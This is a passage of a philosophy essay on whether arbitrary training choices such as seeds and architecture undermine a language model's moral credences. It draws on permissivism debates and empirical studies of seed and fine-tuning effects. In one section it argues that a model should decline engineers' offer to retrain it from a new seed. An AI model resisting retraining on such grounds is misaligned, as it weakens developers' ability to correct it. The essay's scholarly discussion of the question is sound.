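Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide the most direct evidence on seeds. They added 45 complete training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same large collection of English documents. The seed determined both the initial parameters and how the documents were shuffled and split into batches, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

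Overall accuracy hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the fifty runs stood out. Both used the largest model size, and in both the loss had jumped suddenly during training. Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared them with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On two sets of school science questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent, so two runs can get almost the same score while giving different answers to more than a third of the questions. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small have not learned many of the answers.

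Van der Wal and colleagues' tests of gender bias come closer to measuring values. One tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar sentence without the stereotype, and another tests whether it favours male words over female ones. The scores varied a good deal between seeds, but the researchers suspect that the tests are unreliable because some are short or contain poor questions. The results therefore give little reason to think that the seed changed how biased the models were.

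Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next word. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all words of

p × log(p / p′),

where p is one model's probability for a word and p′ is the other's. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If A gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and B did the reverse, the divergence would be 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln(1/4), or about 0.83.

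The models first grew more alike as they learned how common each word is, then became sharply less alike when they began to use context. After about 2,000 steps, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, but the smallest ended up about as different from each other as they had started. Their predictions of the text improved throughout, so models can become more accurate while they grow less alike.

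If larger models continue to converge, seeds may matter less in today's leading systems, which are far bigger than any of these. But the models converged more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. A moral verdict often depends on an adjective like "cruel" or "unfair", though models can differ in their next-word probabilities and still reach the same verdict.

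A seed also affects fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each and tested them for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74 per cent. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where zero means no effect.

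The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaging over the three seeds recovered part of a stable pattern. The averages correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the versions fine-tuned by the models' original developers. The biases are errors of reasoning rather than moral judgments, but they are still habits of judgment that nobody chose.

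### Changing the order of training

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled both the opinions that models learned from and the way they learned them. The opinions came from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions with different groups' answers. The researchers compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They used half of each set for training, with 25 rewordings of every question, and held back the other half to test whether the opinions would carry over to new questions.

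For each pair of groups, the researchers made eleven versions of the training material. The questions stayed the same, but the share of answers from the first group rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. In the 70 per cent version for political party, 70 per cent of the examples used the Democrats' most common answer and the rest used the Republicans'.

Three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, learned from these opinions by three methods:

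- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce the answer in each example.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example contains both groups' answers and marks one as preferred, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other.
- In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model produces eight answers of its own, and training reinforces those that match a target answer.

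Every model started with SFT. Some had no further training, some then went through DPO or GRPO, and some went through both in either order, which makes five training paths. The last stage of each path used the uneven mixture of opinions, and any earlier stages used evenly divided opinions.

On the questions that training covered, the models usually exaggerated the imbalance in the training answers. Among the model's answers that matched either group, Liu and colleagues calculated the share that matched the first group. If 70 per cent of the training answers were Democratic and 85 per cent of the model's were, they recorded an amplification of 15 points. The highest possible average over the eight uneven mixtures, which ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, was 25 points. Across the three models and three pairs of groups, amplification averaged 16.5 points for SFT followed by DPO and 8.9 points for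 SFT followed by GRPO.

DPO and GRPO have different objectives, so that difference is not evidence about the set-up. Swapping their order is a better test, since both models then go through the same three methods. The table gives the amplification in points for each order.

| Model and order | Party | Education | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO then GRPO | 0.2 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Llama, GRPO then DPO | 17.3 | 16.6 | 17.6 |
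| Qwen, DPO then GRPO | 6.1 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, GRPO then DPO | 17.6 | −5.7 | 14.3 |
| OLMo, DPO then GRPO | 4.0 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| OLMo, GRPO then DPO | 8.1 | 14.8 | 15.4 |

Models that finished with DPO amplified more in eight of the nine comparisons, by an average of 8.5 points over all nine. But only the last stage used uneven opinions, so swapping the order also changed which method trained the model on them. DPO had already amplified 7.7 points more than GRPO in the shorter paths, which involved no swap. Most of the apparent effect of order may therefore come from using DPO rather than GRPO on the uneven opinions.

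The same experiment includes a cleaner comparison, in which opinions were evenly divided at every stage, so both orders used the same opinions and methods. Liu and colleagues measured the models' confidence in their answers, from 0 if all the options were equally probable to 1 if one option had all the probability. Confidence was nearly 0.8 when DPO came last and above 0.9 when GRPO came last. On a question with two options, those values mean probabilities of about 97 and 99 per cent for the favoured answer. After SFT alone, confidence was below 0.25, or less than 80 per cent for the favoured answer. The order therefore made some difference to confidence, but either order left the models nearly certain about questions on which their training examples were evenly split.

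The order of GRPO and DPO made a difference of only about 1.4 points on the questions that Liu and colleagues held out of training, which are the better test of inductive bias. On those questions, the models leaned less than their training material did, by an average of 10.3 points with GRPO last and 8.8 points with DPO last.

Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiment with two further seeds. Each seed changed the order of the examples, the starting values of the parameters that fine-tuning added, and the random sampling in GRPO. The share of answers that matched the Democrats typically varied by 1.2 to 7.6 points between seeds, depending on the model and the path. For Llama and Qwen, the gap between the two training orders was much larger than the variation between seeds. For OLMo, the gap was only 4.1 points, but amplification on the path that ended with DPO varied by 8.7 points between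 seeds at a typical mixture, so chance might explain the gap.

These totals don't show whether a different seed changed a model's answer to a particular question. Two runs could each agree with the Democrats on 70 of 100 questions and still disagree with each other on as many as 60.

Models with the same opinions may also differ in how firmly they hold them. Liu and colleagues told Llama models to ignore their earlier instructions and pick the other group's answer. Some of these models favoured the Democrats after two stages of training. Of those, the ones that already did so after the first stage changed 14 per cent of the relevant answers, while the ones that had been neutral changed 39 per cent. The two sets of models had learned from different mixtures, however, so the difference may not be due to order alone.

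Survey opinions are also an imperfect proxy for moral beliefs. OpinionQA covers politics, technology, health, the economy and family life, and some of its questions ask about people's experiences. Someone who thinks a technology will be harmful may be making a prediction rather than a moral judgment. In the main experiment, the models also learned answers without reasons. When Liu and colleagues added written reasoning to the training and let the models reason before answering, the models still followed the majority in their training material but mostly stopped exaggerating it.

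### Architecture and data

Itzhak and colleagues also tested where models' cognitive biases come from. OLMo and T5 each had their own set of fine-tuning instructions, so the researchers trained each model on the other's set as well. Models with the same pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, were more alike than models with the same instructions, so pretraining clearly mattered more. On a scale where 1 means that groups are completely separate and values near 0 mean that they overlap, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.028. Even the groups based on pretraining therefore overlapped a lot.

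*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about morality from the internal states of 14 models. It reports that the models' representations of moral concepts take shape during pretraining and that later training changes them selectively. Neither study can show whether architecture or data is responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in both, as do the model families that Yu and colleagues examined.

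Comparisons between companies have the same problem on a larger scale. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked models from six companies to rate 116 short scenes from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". In one scene, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, and OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty. As a company's models got larger and more capable, their ratings generally moved further from those of a sample of Americans.

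Kirgis says he cannot tell where in training these differences arise. Companies choose their own text, architectures and fine-tuning methods, and a company's larger models are often also its newer ones. To separate the effects of architecture and data, someone would have to train one company's architecture on another's data and vice versa, as Itzhak and colleagues did with instruction data.

Checking that two sets of training data contain the same moral opinions may not be enough to show that they will affect a model's values in the same way. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer general test questions, including school mathematics problems, and then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up a little of their teachers' leanings, although nothing in the training material asked for an opinion. Those with opposite teachers ended up 1.0 to 5.6 points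 apart on average, depending on the model and the questions.

None of these studies changes the architecture alone and then measures moral judgment. Van der Wal and colleagues came closest by training models of five sizes on the same documents, but they did not ask the models any moral questions. Adding layers can make very wide networks favour sweeping rules, but these studies do not test whether such a change would alter how a language model judges a white lie.

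## If many priors are rational, does it matter where one's own came from?

Suppose someone ran the missing experiment and found that A and B differ about white lies, with credences that average 0.8 and 0.2 over hundreds of wordings of the question. Subjective Bayesians, who hold that many different priors are rational, have a quick answer to the worry this raises. A's set-up gave it one rational prior, and B's gave it another. A would have ended up with a rational belief either way, so it has no reason to care which one it got.

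Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, accepts this conclusion for many human beliefs but rejects the quick argument for it, because that argument makes a belief look arbitrary even to the person who holds it. Someone who thinks the opposite view is just as likely to be true has, in effect, stopped believing her own. A better argument has to explain how a person can regard a rival view as equally rational and still think her own more likely to be true.

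### Several rational answers to one question

Permissivism is the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Schoenfield defends a strong form, on which the same evidence can permit one person to believe p and another to believe not-p. A and B can both be rational only if the strong form is true, since their credences are on opposite sides of 0.5.

Part of Schoenfield's case concerns the precision required by the rival view, uniqueness, which holds that any body of evidence allows exactly one rational attitude to a proposition. Anyone who accepts uniqueness must think there is an exact number of black ravens a person has to see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. Schoenfield doubts that rational capacities could pick out 28 rather than 27. They are general capacities that rule out some responses without determining a single one. It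 is at least as hard to believe that there is an exact threshold for moral beliefs about white lies, where the evidence consists of stories and arguments about trust and kindness that nobody knows how to count.

On Schoenfield's view, what it is rational to believe depends on both the evidence and the reasoner's epistemic standards, which are ways of going from evidence to belief that the reasoner takes to lead to the truth. Schoenfield says a Bayesian can think of these standards as her prior and conditional probabilities. The evidence supports p by Anna's standards and not-p by Bob's, but no single set of standards supports both. Schoenfield thinks that more than one set of standards is rational, but not that every set is.

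Schoenfield also uses standards to answer the charge of arbitrariness. Sally, an atheist, may grant that theism is as rational as her own view but still think that her way of weighing the evidence is more likely to lead to the truth. She cannot defend her standards without relying on them, but neither can a believer in uniqueness, who has to use her own standards to argue that they are the only rational ones. Schoenfield concedes one difference. The believer in uniqueness can credit her successes to a rational capacity and expect it to keep working, whereas the permissivist has to say that people whose rational standards lead them to the truth are simply lucky. In A's case, that luck may have come from a random number generator.

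### White's belief pill

Roger White's objection to permissivism makes this reliance on luck look unattractive. Suppose one pill makes people believe p and another makes them believe not-p. A permissivist who thinks the evidence permits both beliefs can either study the evidence or take one of the pills at random. Either way she will have a belief that the evidence permits, so she seems to have no reason to prefer studying, even though nobody who wanted the truth would choose the pill.

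Schoenfield replies that a pill could work in two ways. If it changes the permissivist's belief but not her standards, she may end up with a belief that conflicts with those standards, which she takes to be her best guide to the truth. If it changes her standards too, she will have no complaint afterwards. But she has to choose by her present standards, and by those standards the new ones are less likely to lead her to the truth. So she should study the evidence. Taking the pill looks as good as studying the evidence only from a neutral standpoint, which she does not occupy.

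For A, retraining from a new seed would be a pill of the second kind. (Schoenfield and Vavova write only about people, so the application to A and B, here and below, extends their arguments.) Suppose engineers offer to retrain A from another seed before it gives its final answer about white lies. The data would be the same and, on the permissivist's assumption, the result would be just as rational. If A wants its final answer to be true, it should still decline, because by its present standards an answer of 0.2 would be less accurate than 0.8.

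The reply depends on what standards are. *Arbitrary switching and concern for truth* describes a common form of the reply, in which standards are commitments about how much gaining true beliefs matters compared with avoiding false ones. It therefore treats a change of standards as a special kind of transformative choice. Such commitments alone could not explain why A and B disagree, because the two models trained on the same objective, which penalises confident errors equally in both. The permissivist needs Schoenfield's broader sense of "standards", which includes priors.

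### Drugs, zaps and upbringings

So far, the permissivist has a reason to keep her belief while she knows nothing about its cause. Schoenfield then asks whether learning the cause changes anything, starting with cases where it clearly does.

In DRUG, a student works through a logic problem and concludes that p. She then learns that her teacher flipped a coin and, if it landed tails, slipped her a drug that makes people get nearly all such problems wrong. In ZAPPER, a woman with no view about p looks at evidence that entails either p or not-p, and concludes that p. She then learns that a scientist flipped a coin to decide which conclusion would seem to her to have a good argument, and zapped her brain accordingly. Schoenfield thinks both women should lose confidence, and she sees two possible reasons: their beliefs might be irrational, or they might be false.

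Neither woman can escape by arguing that p is true, that she believes p, and that the coin must therefore have landed well. That argument relies on the very reasoning in doubt. Schoenfield's two principles exclude it:

- **Rational Independence.** Suppose that, independently of her reasoning about p, a person reasonably thinks there is a significant chance that if she concluded p in her present circumstances, her belief would not be rational. If she then finds herself believing p because of that reasoning, she should significantly reduce her confidence.
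- **Truth Independence.** This is the same principle with "true" in place of "rational".

The two principles give the same result for DRUG and ZAPPER. Before starting the logic problem, a student who knew about the coin would expect to reach an irrational and false conclusion almost half the time. The principles give different results for COMMUNITY, in which a woman who grows up among religious people thinks hard about their arguments and believes in God. She then learns that she finds the arguments convincing only because of her community, and that the same evidence would have made her an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere.

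Schoenfield assumes that the evidence about God permits both views and that either upbringing would have given the woman rational standards. On those assumptions, her belief was certain to be rational, so Rational Independence does not require her to revise it. Truth Independence does, because if she sets aside her reasoning about religion, she has no view about whether God exists, but she knows that her community would make her a believer either way. She should therefore think there is a significant chance that her belief is false. Whether she has to revise it depends on which principle is correct.

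Schoenfield tests Truth Independence with a case that has no irrelevant influence. Caveman is perfectly rational and considers the arguments about God alone in a cave, where no community, drug or scientist can affect him. He concludes that God exists, for the same reasons as the woman in COMMUNITY, and he recognises that someone could rationally conclude the opposite from the same evidence. Truth Independence requires him to set aside both his reasoning and the standards behind it, which leaves him neutral. He then cannot argue that his belief is probably true because it is rational, since the opposite belief would be rational too. So he has to think there is a significant chance that his belief is false, and the principle requires him to give it up.

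This argument applies whoever Caveman is and whatever he believes. If Truth Independence is correct, anyone who knows that the evidence permits both belief and disbelief must give up her belief, so the evidence never really permitted both. Permissivists therefore have to reject the principle, and without it they have no reason to think that the woman in COMMUNITY should revise her belief. Believers in uniqueness can usually satisfy Truth Independence, because someone who has no reason to think her reasoning went wrong can assume that it was rational and expect most rational beliefs to be true.

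I find the argument convincing as a conditional, but a critic who is more certain that Caveman should lose confidence than that permissivism is true will use it to reject permissivism. The argument does establish that the cause of a belief makes no further difference in a permissive case, because Caveman is no better off than the woman in COMMUNITY. If the data about white lies permit both 0.8 and 0.2, and A still ought to move towards the middle, a model whose set-up was the only possible one ought to move too.

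Schoenfield makes the same distinction about disagreements between equally competent people. Suppose two friends who have been right equally often work out their shares of a restaurant bill and get different amounts. Each should lose confidence, because at least one of them has reasoned badly. In a permissive case, they could both have reasoned well. Most of the evidence that seeds change a model's answers comes from cases like the restaurant bill. The runs disagreed about more than a third of the school science questions, each of which had one correct answer, so permissivism would not protect their beliefs.

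### Refusing the pill and keeping the belief

Schoenfield admits that her two pieces of advice sound odd together: "don't take the pill, but if you do, don't worry about having taken it." She makes the difficulty precise with a principle called Reflection, a version of which Bas van Fraassen introduced. Under this principle, if you know that you will later hold some attitude rationally and without having lost any information, you ought to hold it now. The idea is that your later self is better informed, so you should treat her as an expert.

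In an example of White's, a student who has no view on the analytic/synthetic distinction learns that Oxford has accepted her and Harvard has not. She knows that Oxford will lead her, rationally, to accept the distinction. By Reflection, the principle that one should now believe what one expects to believe rationally later, she ought to accept it now because of an admissions letter, which is absurd. But a permissivist who says the student should stay neutral has to explain why she should distrust a belief that she will later be entitled to keep.

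Schoenfield answers that permissivists should never have accepted Reflection in this form. An atheist who thinks that theism is equally rational may admit that the local priest knows far more about the Bible than she does. She still won't defer to him about whether Jesus performed miracles, because he weighs the evidence differently. To count as an expert for her, someone must share her standards as well as being rational and better informed. Schoenfield therefore restricts the principle to cases in which the later self has the same standards as the present one, and calls the result Permissive Reflection. It does not apply to the student, because Oxford will change her standards.

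The restriction removes the contradiction because both pieces of advice now follow from the same rule, which is to judge by the standards you have. Before taking the pill, a person judges by her old standards, which count against it, and afterwards by her new ones, which support her new belief. Some discomfort remains, because if A and B each apply the rule faithfully, each will refuse to be retrained as the other.

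The example of the priest also applies to people who use these models. If a woman asks A whether she may tell her brother that she loved his novel, the permissivist's defence of A's belief gives her no reason to adopt it. If she weighs honesty against kindness as B does, A's greater knowledge is like the priest's. A developer who has to release one of the two models is in a similar position unless she shares one model's standards. So even if permissivism entitles A to its opinion, it weakens A's claim to advise anyone who weighs the evidence differently.

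### How a permissivist can still be wrong

Vavova thinks that permissivism offers much less protection than this suggests. She argues first that evidence about the cause of a belief might be evidence that the belief is false, not just irrational. Schoenfield's argument about Caveman is a reply to this point, but it does not affect Vavova's other one. Even if only irrationality matters, a person whose standards are perfectly rational may have violated them. Someone whose standards require consistency, for example, may accept inconsistent beliefs because of bias, poor memory or wishful thinking. If she learns that one of these influenced her, she has a reason to doubt her belief, however many other sets of standards are rational. Only a permissivism on which anything at all is rational could exclude such evidence, and few permissivists hold that view.

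Schoenfield agrees, so they disagree about how often an irrelevant influence is a sign of this kind of error. For A, the answer may depend on which part of the set-up made its credence differ from B's. If only the seed differed, A and B may resemble two samples from the beliefs of one Bayesian, whose credence would be 0.5 if the runs divided evenly. If A's standards are that Bayesian's prior, then A's credence of 0.8 violates them, and so does B's credence of 0.2. The seed would then have caused a departure from rational standards rather than given A and B different ones.

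A defender of A could say that A's standards include whatever its seed contributed, because the prior belongs to the training procedure and A may not represent it anywhere. Then 0.8 might be exactly what A's standards support. Choosing between these descriptions requires a view on whether a network has standards. A difference in architecture is easier for the permissivist to explain, since it can change the prior itself.

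There is also direct evidence that models break rules they would presumably accept. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold Reddit users' conflicts in the third person, more than a quarter of the models' verdicts changed. Few standards for judging blame would allow this if the retelling kept the facts the same. If A's view of white lies shifts in the same way, A has a reason for doubt that permissivism can't remove. But that reason would come from A's inconsistency, which we can measure without knowing A's seed.

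### Early and late influences

Schoenfield's treatment of Cohen suggests another way to distinguish parts of a set-up. Even if the evidence about the analytic/synthetic distinction is permissive, she is less confident that Cohen may keep his belief (the case she calls SCHOOL) than that the woman in COMMUNITY may keep hers. Cohen already had standards when he arrived at Oxford, and they may have supported some view of the distinction. If Oxford led him away from that view, his belief may conflict with his other beliefs and standards in ways he hasn't noticed. A religious upbringing comes before most of a person's other beliefs and helps shape them, so a belief that dates from it is less likely to conflict with the rest.

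Architecture and initial parameters look like the extreme case of an upbringing. Engineers fix them before training, when the network has no standards to violate, and everything it learns afterwards depends on them. An architecture that favoured sweeping moral rules would presumably favour them for promises and theft as well as for lies, so A's strictness about white lies would fit its other views. This fit would show only that A is consistent, because a bias that affects every moral judgment in the same direction could produce a coherent set of false beliefs.

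Vavova's account also implies that the deepest influences don't require revision, though for a different reason. She imagines a Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To check his belief in the distinction independently, he would have to set aside everything he thinks, which would leave him nothing to check it with. He therefore can't have the independent reason for doubt that Vavova requires, so he need not revise. A would be in the same position if it had to set aside everything its architecture had affected.

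Choices about fine-tuning resemble SCHOOL. By then a model has learned from a vast amount of text, and it may already lean one way on white lies. Itzhak and colleagues' results on cognitive biases suggest that a single fine-tuning seed can move a model away from the tendency its earlier training gave it. If developers have kept the version of A from before fine-tuning, they can check for this by asking it about white lies. Cohen could not do the same, because he had no copy of his 1961 self to question.

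The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a model that has only learned to predict text may have no settled standards of its own, because it can continue a strict sermon as readily as a defence of tact. Its first standards might then come from fine-tuning, which would make fine-tuning an early influence rather than a late one. Second, an early cause can have late effects. The PolyPythias runs had different seeds from the start, yet their agreement on science questions fell only later in training. Schoenfield's distinction depends on when beliefs and standards form, so knowing that engineers chose the seed at the start isn't enough to apply it.

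### Are both priors rational?

The argument so far assumes that A's and B's priors are both rational. Schoenfield makes the corresponding assumption about COMMUNITY without argument, and she invites readers who disagree to substitute their own permissive case. The assumption about the models, however, needs an argument.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen, whom Schoenfield quotes, suggests a test. If a group's view is unreasonable, we should be able to locate the mistake, perhaps a principle whose rejection strikes us as crazy or perverse. A's and B's views on white lies both pass. A's is supported by people's wish to be able to trust praise, and B's by the fact that a kind word about a finished novel does little harm. A model's approval of torture for fun would fail the test, and it would be no defense that the model's prior was one of many.

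However, a reasonable answer about white lies does not prove that the prior behind it was reasonable. If A began at 0.5, B began at about 0.06, so B was about 94 per cent confident that such lies are acceptable before it had seen any evidence. Some permissivists would allow that prior, but one who places substantial limits on standards, as Schoenfield is inclined to, might ask what justified such confidence.

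Engineers keep the architectures and learning rates that predict text well. This is some reason to expect a sensible prior about what people will write, but a much weaker reason to expect one about what is right. Religious communities hand down standards that generations have lived by and argued over. Models also learn from a record of those arguments, but A and B share that record, and they differ because of choices that nobody examined for their moral effects.

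Training can also produce confidence that few standards of rationality would support. Liu and colleagues' models became nearly certain of their answers after training on evenly divided opinions. A permissivist could call this near-certainty rational only if the models' priors were already very lopsided or the opinions were poor evidence about the questions. The finding concerns training methods more than set-ups, but it still gives us reason not to presume that a trained model's credences are rational.

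A may also be unable to tell whether the question is permissive. Schoenfield rejects as implausible the idea that nobody can ever know this, but A needs to know it about one particular question, which is harder. Suppose A thinks the data are equally likely to permit both views or only one, and has no independent idea which one that would be. Setting its own reasoning aside, A should then think there is a 25 per cent chance that its belief is irrational. If that chance is significant, as it seems to be, Rational Independence requires A to lose confidence even if permissivism is true. The permissivist defence therefore works fully only for a model with good reason to think that rational standards can differ on the question.

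### Keeping a belief from a position of doubt

In the later *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* (2023), Schoenfield offers a defence that does not require A to establish that its prior is rational. She describes how someone who already doubts a belief might decide whether to keep it. In her sense, you regard a belief as arbitrarily formed if you think you were as likely to form it if it was false as if it was true. A's belief looks this way once A sets aside its view of white lies and the reasoning behind it. Agreement among models would not help. If 70 per cent of seeds led to A's verdict whatever the truth about white lies, a model that began with a credence of 0.5 in that verdict would still have only an even chance of ending up on the right side.

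Schoenfield uses the way we measure accuracy to explain why someone who cares about the truth should avoid an even chance of being right. She argues that we value accuracy in a way that makes a person with a precise credence expect it to do better than any other. The loss that language models minimise in training has this property. By that measure, a credence of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69 whether the claim is true or false. An even chance of ending at 0.8 or 0.2, regardless of the truth, gets an average penalty of 0.92, so a model at 0.5 would do better to stay there. If the penalty were just the distance between the credence and the truth, moving would have the same average penalty as staying.

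The argument works only for someone with a precise credence. Schoenfield distinguishes a credence of 0.5 from having no opinion. Someone whose credence that a coin will land heads is exactly 0.5 will favour heads on learning that the coin is even slightly biased towards heads. A student who has read many conflicting neuroscience papers may not favour either side even after learning that one of the studies was a little larger than she thought. We might describe her state as a range of credences, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.9. Anyone with a precise credence in that range would expect it to be the most accurate, so the range as a whole does not count against any credence within it. Schoenfield goes through the usual decision rules and finds none that would make the student prefer having no opinion to having a precise credence within the range, though Schoenfield allows that she may have missed a reason.

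She applies this to her own belief that people are not reincarnated, which she thinks she owes to her upbringing. When she doubts it and the cluster of beliefs that support it, she finds she has no opinion, so she sees no accuracy-based objection to returning to her belief. She might have to return with less confidence, though. For instance, if her range stopped below 0.99, it would not support returning to a credence above 0.99.

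She also denies that concern for accuracy could lead anyone to take up such doubts, because a person who relies on a belief will expect to be most accurate by keeping it. On her account, doubt is something that happens to people rather than a conclusion they reach by reasoning. In a model, whether such doubt arises might depend on fine-tuning.

This account also treats doubts about the seed differently from doubts about the architecture. If A doubts its view because of its seed, it can set aside the seed's contribution and keep the prior it shares with every other run of the same kind. Where the comparison with a single Bayesian holds, A is left with a precise credence, which would be 0.5 if the runs divide evenly. Returning to 0.8 would then be a gamble of the kind that Schoenfield avoids. If A doubts its view because of its architecture, it has no shared prior to return to and no obvious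 way to average over all the networks that engineers might have built. It would then have no opinion, perhaps represented by a range of credences that includes 0.8. A could return to 0.8, and B could return to 0.2 on the same grounds.

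## If only one prior is rational, does a different set-up reveal an error?

Someone who accepts uniqueness thinks the training data make exactly one credence about white lies rational, so they cannot let both models return to their answers of 0.8 and 0.2. On this view, at least one model has made an error, and nobody chose either set-up based on which would judge white lies better.

When two people disagree, a believer in uniqueness can often still call both rational, because they may have different evidence. Schoenfield discusses Alvin Goldman's suggestion that even jurors who hear the same testimony have different evidence, because each has learned different things over a lifetime. This explanation doesn't apply to A and B, because engineers gave them exactly the same data.

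### From any coherent prior to exactly one

Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, places Bayesian views on a spectrum. All Bayesians, in his sense, hold that credences should obey the axioms of probability and that reasoners should conditionalize. A reasoner's prior and evidence then determine everything she ought to believe, so the dispute is about which priors she may start from. Extreme permissive Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the axioms, moderate permissive Bayesians allow more than one of these but not all, and impermissive Bayesians allow exactly one. Impermissive Bayesianism is therefore the strictest form of objective Bayesianism.

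The extreme view is hard to defend. Suppose all you know about an event is that it has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Your credence in it should presumably be 0.5, but the axioms alone would permit 0.99. Meacham thinks principles that tie credences to known chances give us a strong reason to reject the view.

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds also counts against the view that any coherent prior is rational. Call something "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. Suppose every emerald observed before the date is green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail this, so conditionalizing on it raises the credence in each and leaves their ratio unchanged. Anyone who thinks a rational person must end up expecting green emeralds therefore needs a rule about priors. But, as Meacham points out, a moderate can ban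 the priors that favour grue and still allow many others. So examples of absurd priors don't show that only one prior is rational.

Meacham also divides the impermissive view into the claim that each reasoner has only one permissible prior and the claim that the same priors are permissible for everyone. Someone could accept the first claim without the second and say that A and B each have the one prior that is right for them. That would clear both models of error, but it requires an explanation of what makes a prior right for A in particular. If A's own set-up makes it right, A could never have had a wrong prior, whatever the engineers did.

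### White's case for uniqueness

*Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze, 2022) sets out the 2014 version of Roger White's main argument. If evidence supports a claim, it does so necessarily, and it cannot also support the claim's denial. It is rational to believe a claim exactly when one's total evidence supports it. So if one person rationally believes that white lies are wrong, nobody with the same total evidence can rationally believe that they are not.

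An obvious objection is that what a piece of evidence supports seems to vary. A petrol gauge that reads "Full" supports the conclusion that the tank is full, but if someone has crossed the wires, it supports the opposite. White replies that the reading supports nothing by itself. We have to combine it with what we know about the wiring, and it is hard to see how the combined evidence could have supported a different conclusion.

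Permissivists answer that the reasoner's prior is missing too, and that support depends on it as well as on the evidence. Meacham argues that, for a Bayesian, denying that support depends on the prior just restates uniqueness. The argument permissivists are answering therefore gives them no new reason to change their minds, though it explains why uniqueness attracts people who think support depends on the evidence alone.

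White also has an argument about action, which Meacham reconstructs. Suppose a juror is rationally confident that Smith is a murderer, but the evidence would also permit enough doubt to acquit him. If both attitudes are rational, it seems that she could vote to free a man she is confident is guilty and still do as well as the evidence allows. Meacham replies that this argument mixes two accounts of what she should do. On the usual account, she should act on her own credences, so she should convict. On the other, she may act on any credences that would be rational, so she need not follow her own. A permissivist who accepts the usual account can likewise say that A should act on a credence of 0.8, even if 0.2 would have been rational too.

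Meacham's reply to another of White's arguments matters more for machines. The argument resembles White's belief-pill objection, with a coin toss in place of the pill. Meacham answers that how a person may form a belief is a separate question from how many beliefs the evidence permits. A believer in uniqueness could even hold that coin tosses and brainwashing are harmless if the resulting belief fits the evidence. If that is right, and A happens to have the one rational prior, the fact that a random number generator helped produce the prior doesn't make it defective. A's history would matter only as evidence about whether A has that prior.

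*On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* also concludes that White's arguments against the view that evidence can permit both belief and disbelief fail. Others have tried to shift the burden onto permissivists. *Is Epistemic Permissivism Intuitive* denies that the examples permissivists usually cite give their view even initial support. According to *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, permissivists cannot explain why a permissive case is permissive, or how permissive it is. It seems fair to ask for such an explanation in the case of white lies. A permissivist who says the data allow both 0.8 and 0.2 should be able to say whether they also allow 0.05.

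Tokhadze's own argument uses a weaker premise than White's. Tokhadze assumes only that there is an objective fact about whether some evidence is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, and that equally informed rational people cannot differ about it. Evidence raises a Bayesian's credence in a hypothesis exactly when it is more likely if the hypothesis is true, so the same evidence cannot rationally make one person more confident and another less. The same new evidence therefore cannot rationally lead two people with open minds to opposite beliefs.

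This argument doesn't apply to A and B if they agree on the likelihoods. With the earlier priors of 0.5 for A and about 0.06 for B, the data made both models more confident that white lies are wrong, but B's prior was not neutral.

The same holds for other starting points. Suppose belief requires a credence above 0.7, a figure Tokhadze uses for illustration, so that an open-minded reasoner's credence is between 0.3 and 0.7. The odds of two such reasoners differ by a factor of at most 5.4, but A's and B's differ by a factor of 16. At least one of the models must therefore have had a belief about white lies, one way or the other, before it saw any data. Tokhadze's premise allows this because it puts no limit on priors, and only a restriction on priors could show that a model was wrong to start where it did.

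### What uniqueness implies for A and B

On a strict reading of uniqueness, if the rational credence is 0.79, then A is irrational at 0.8, and so is nearly every human who has thought about the matter. The size of the error is more informative. A's odds are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 4. If the rational odds are even, each model is off by a factor of four, and if they are closer to A's, B is off by more. So whatever the rational credence is, at least one model's odds are off by a factor of four or more.

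If uniqueness is true, we also have less need to know what kind of difference a seed makes. A permissivist has to ask whether the seed gave A standards of its own or caused it to depart from standards it shares with B. A believer in uniqueness can reach her verdict without answering that question, because A and B have the same evidence and different credences either way.

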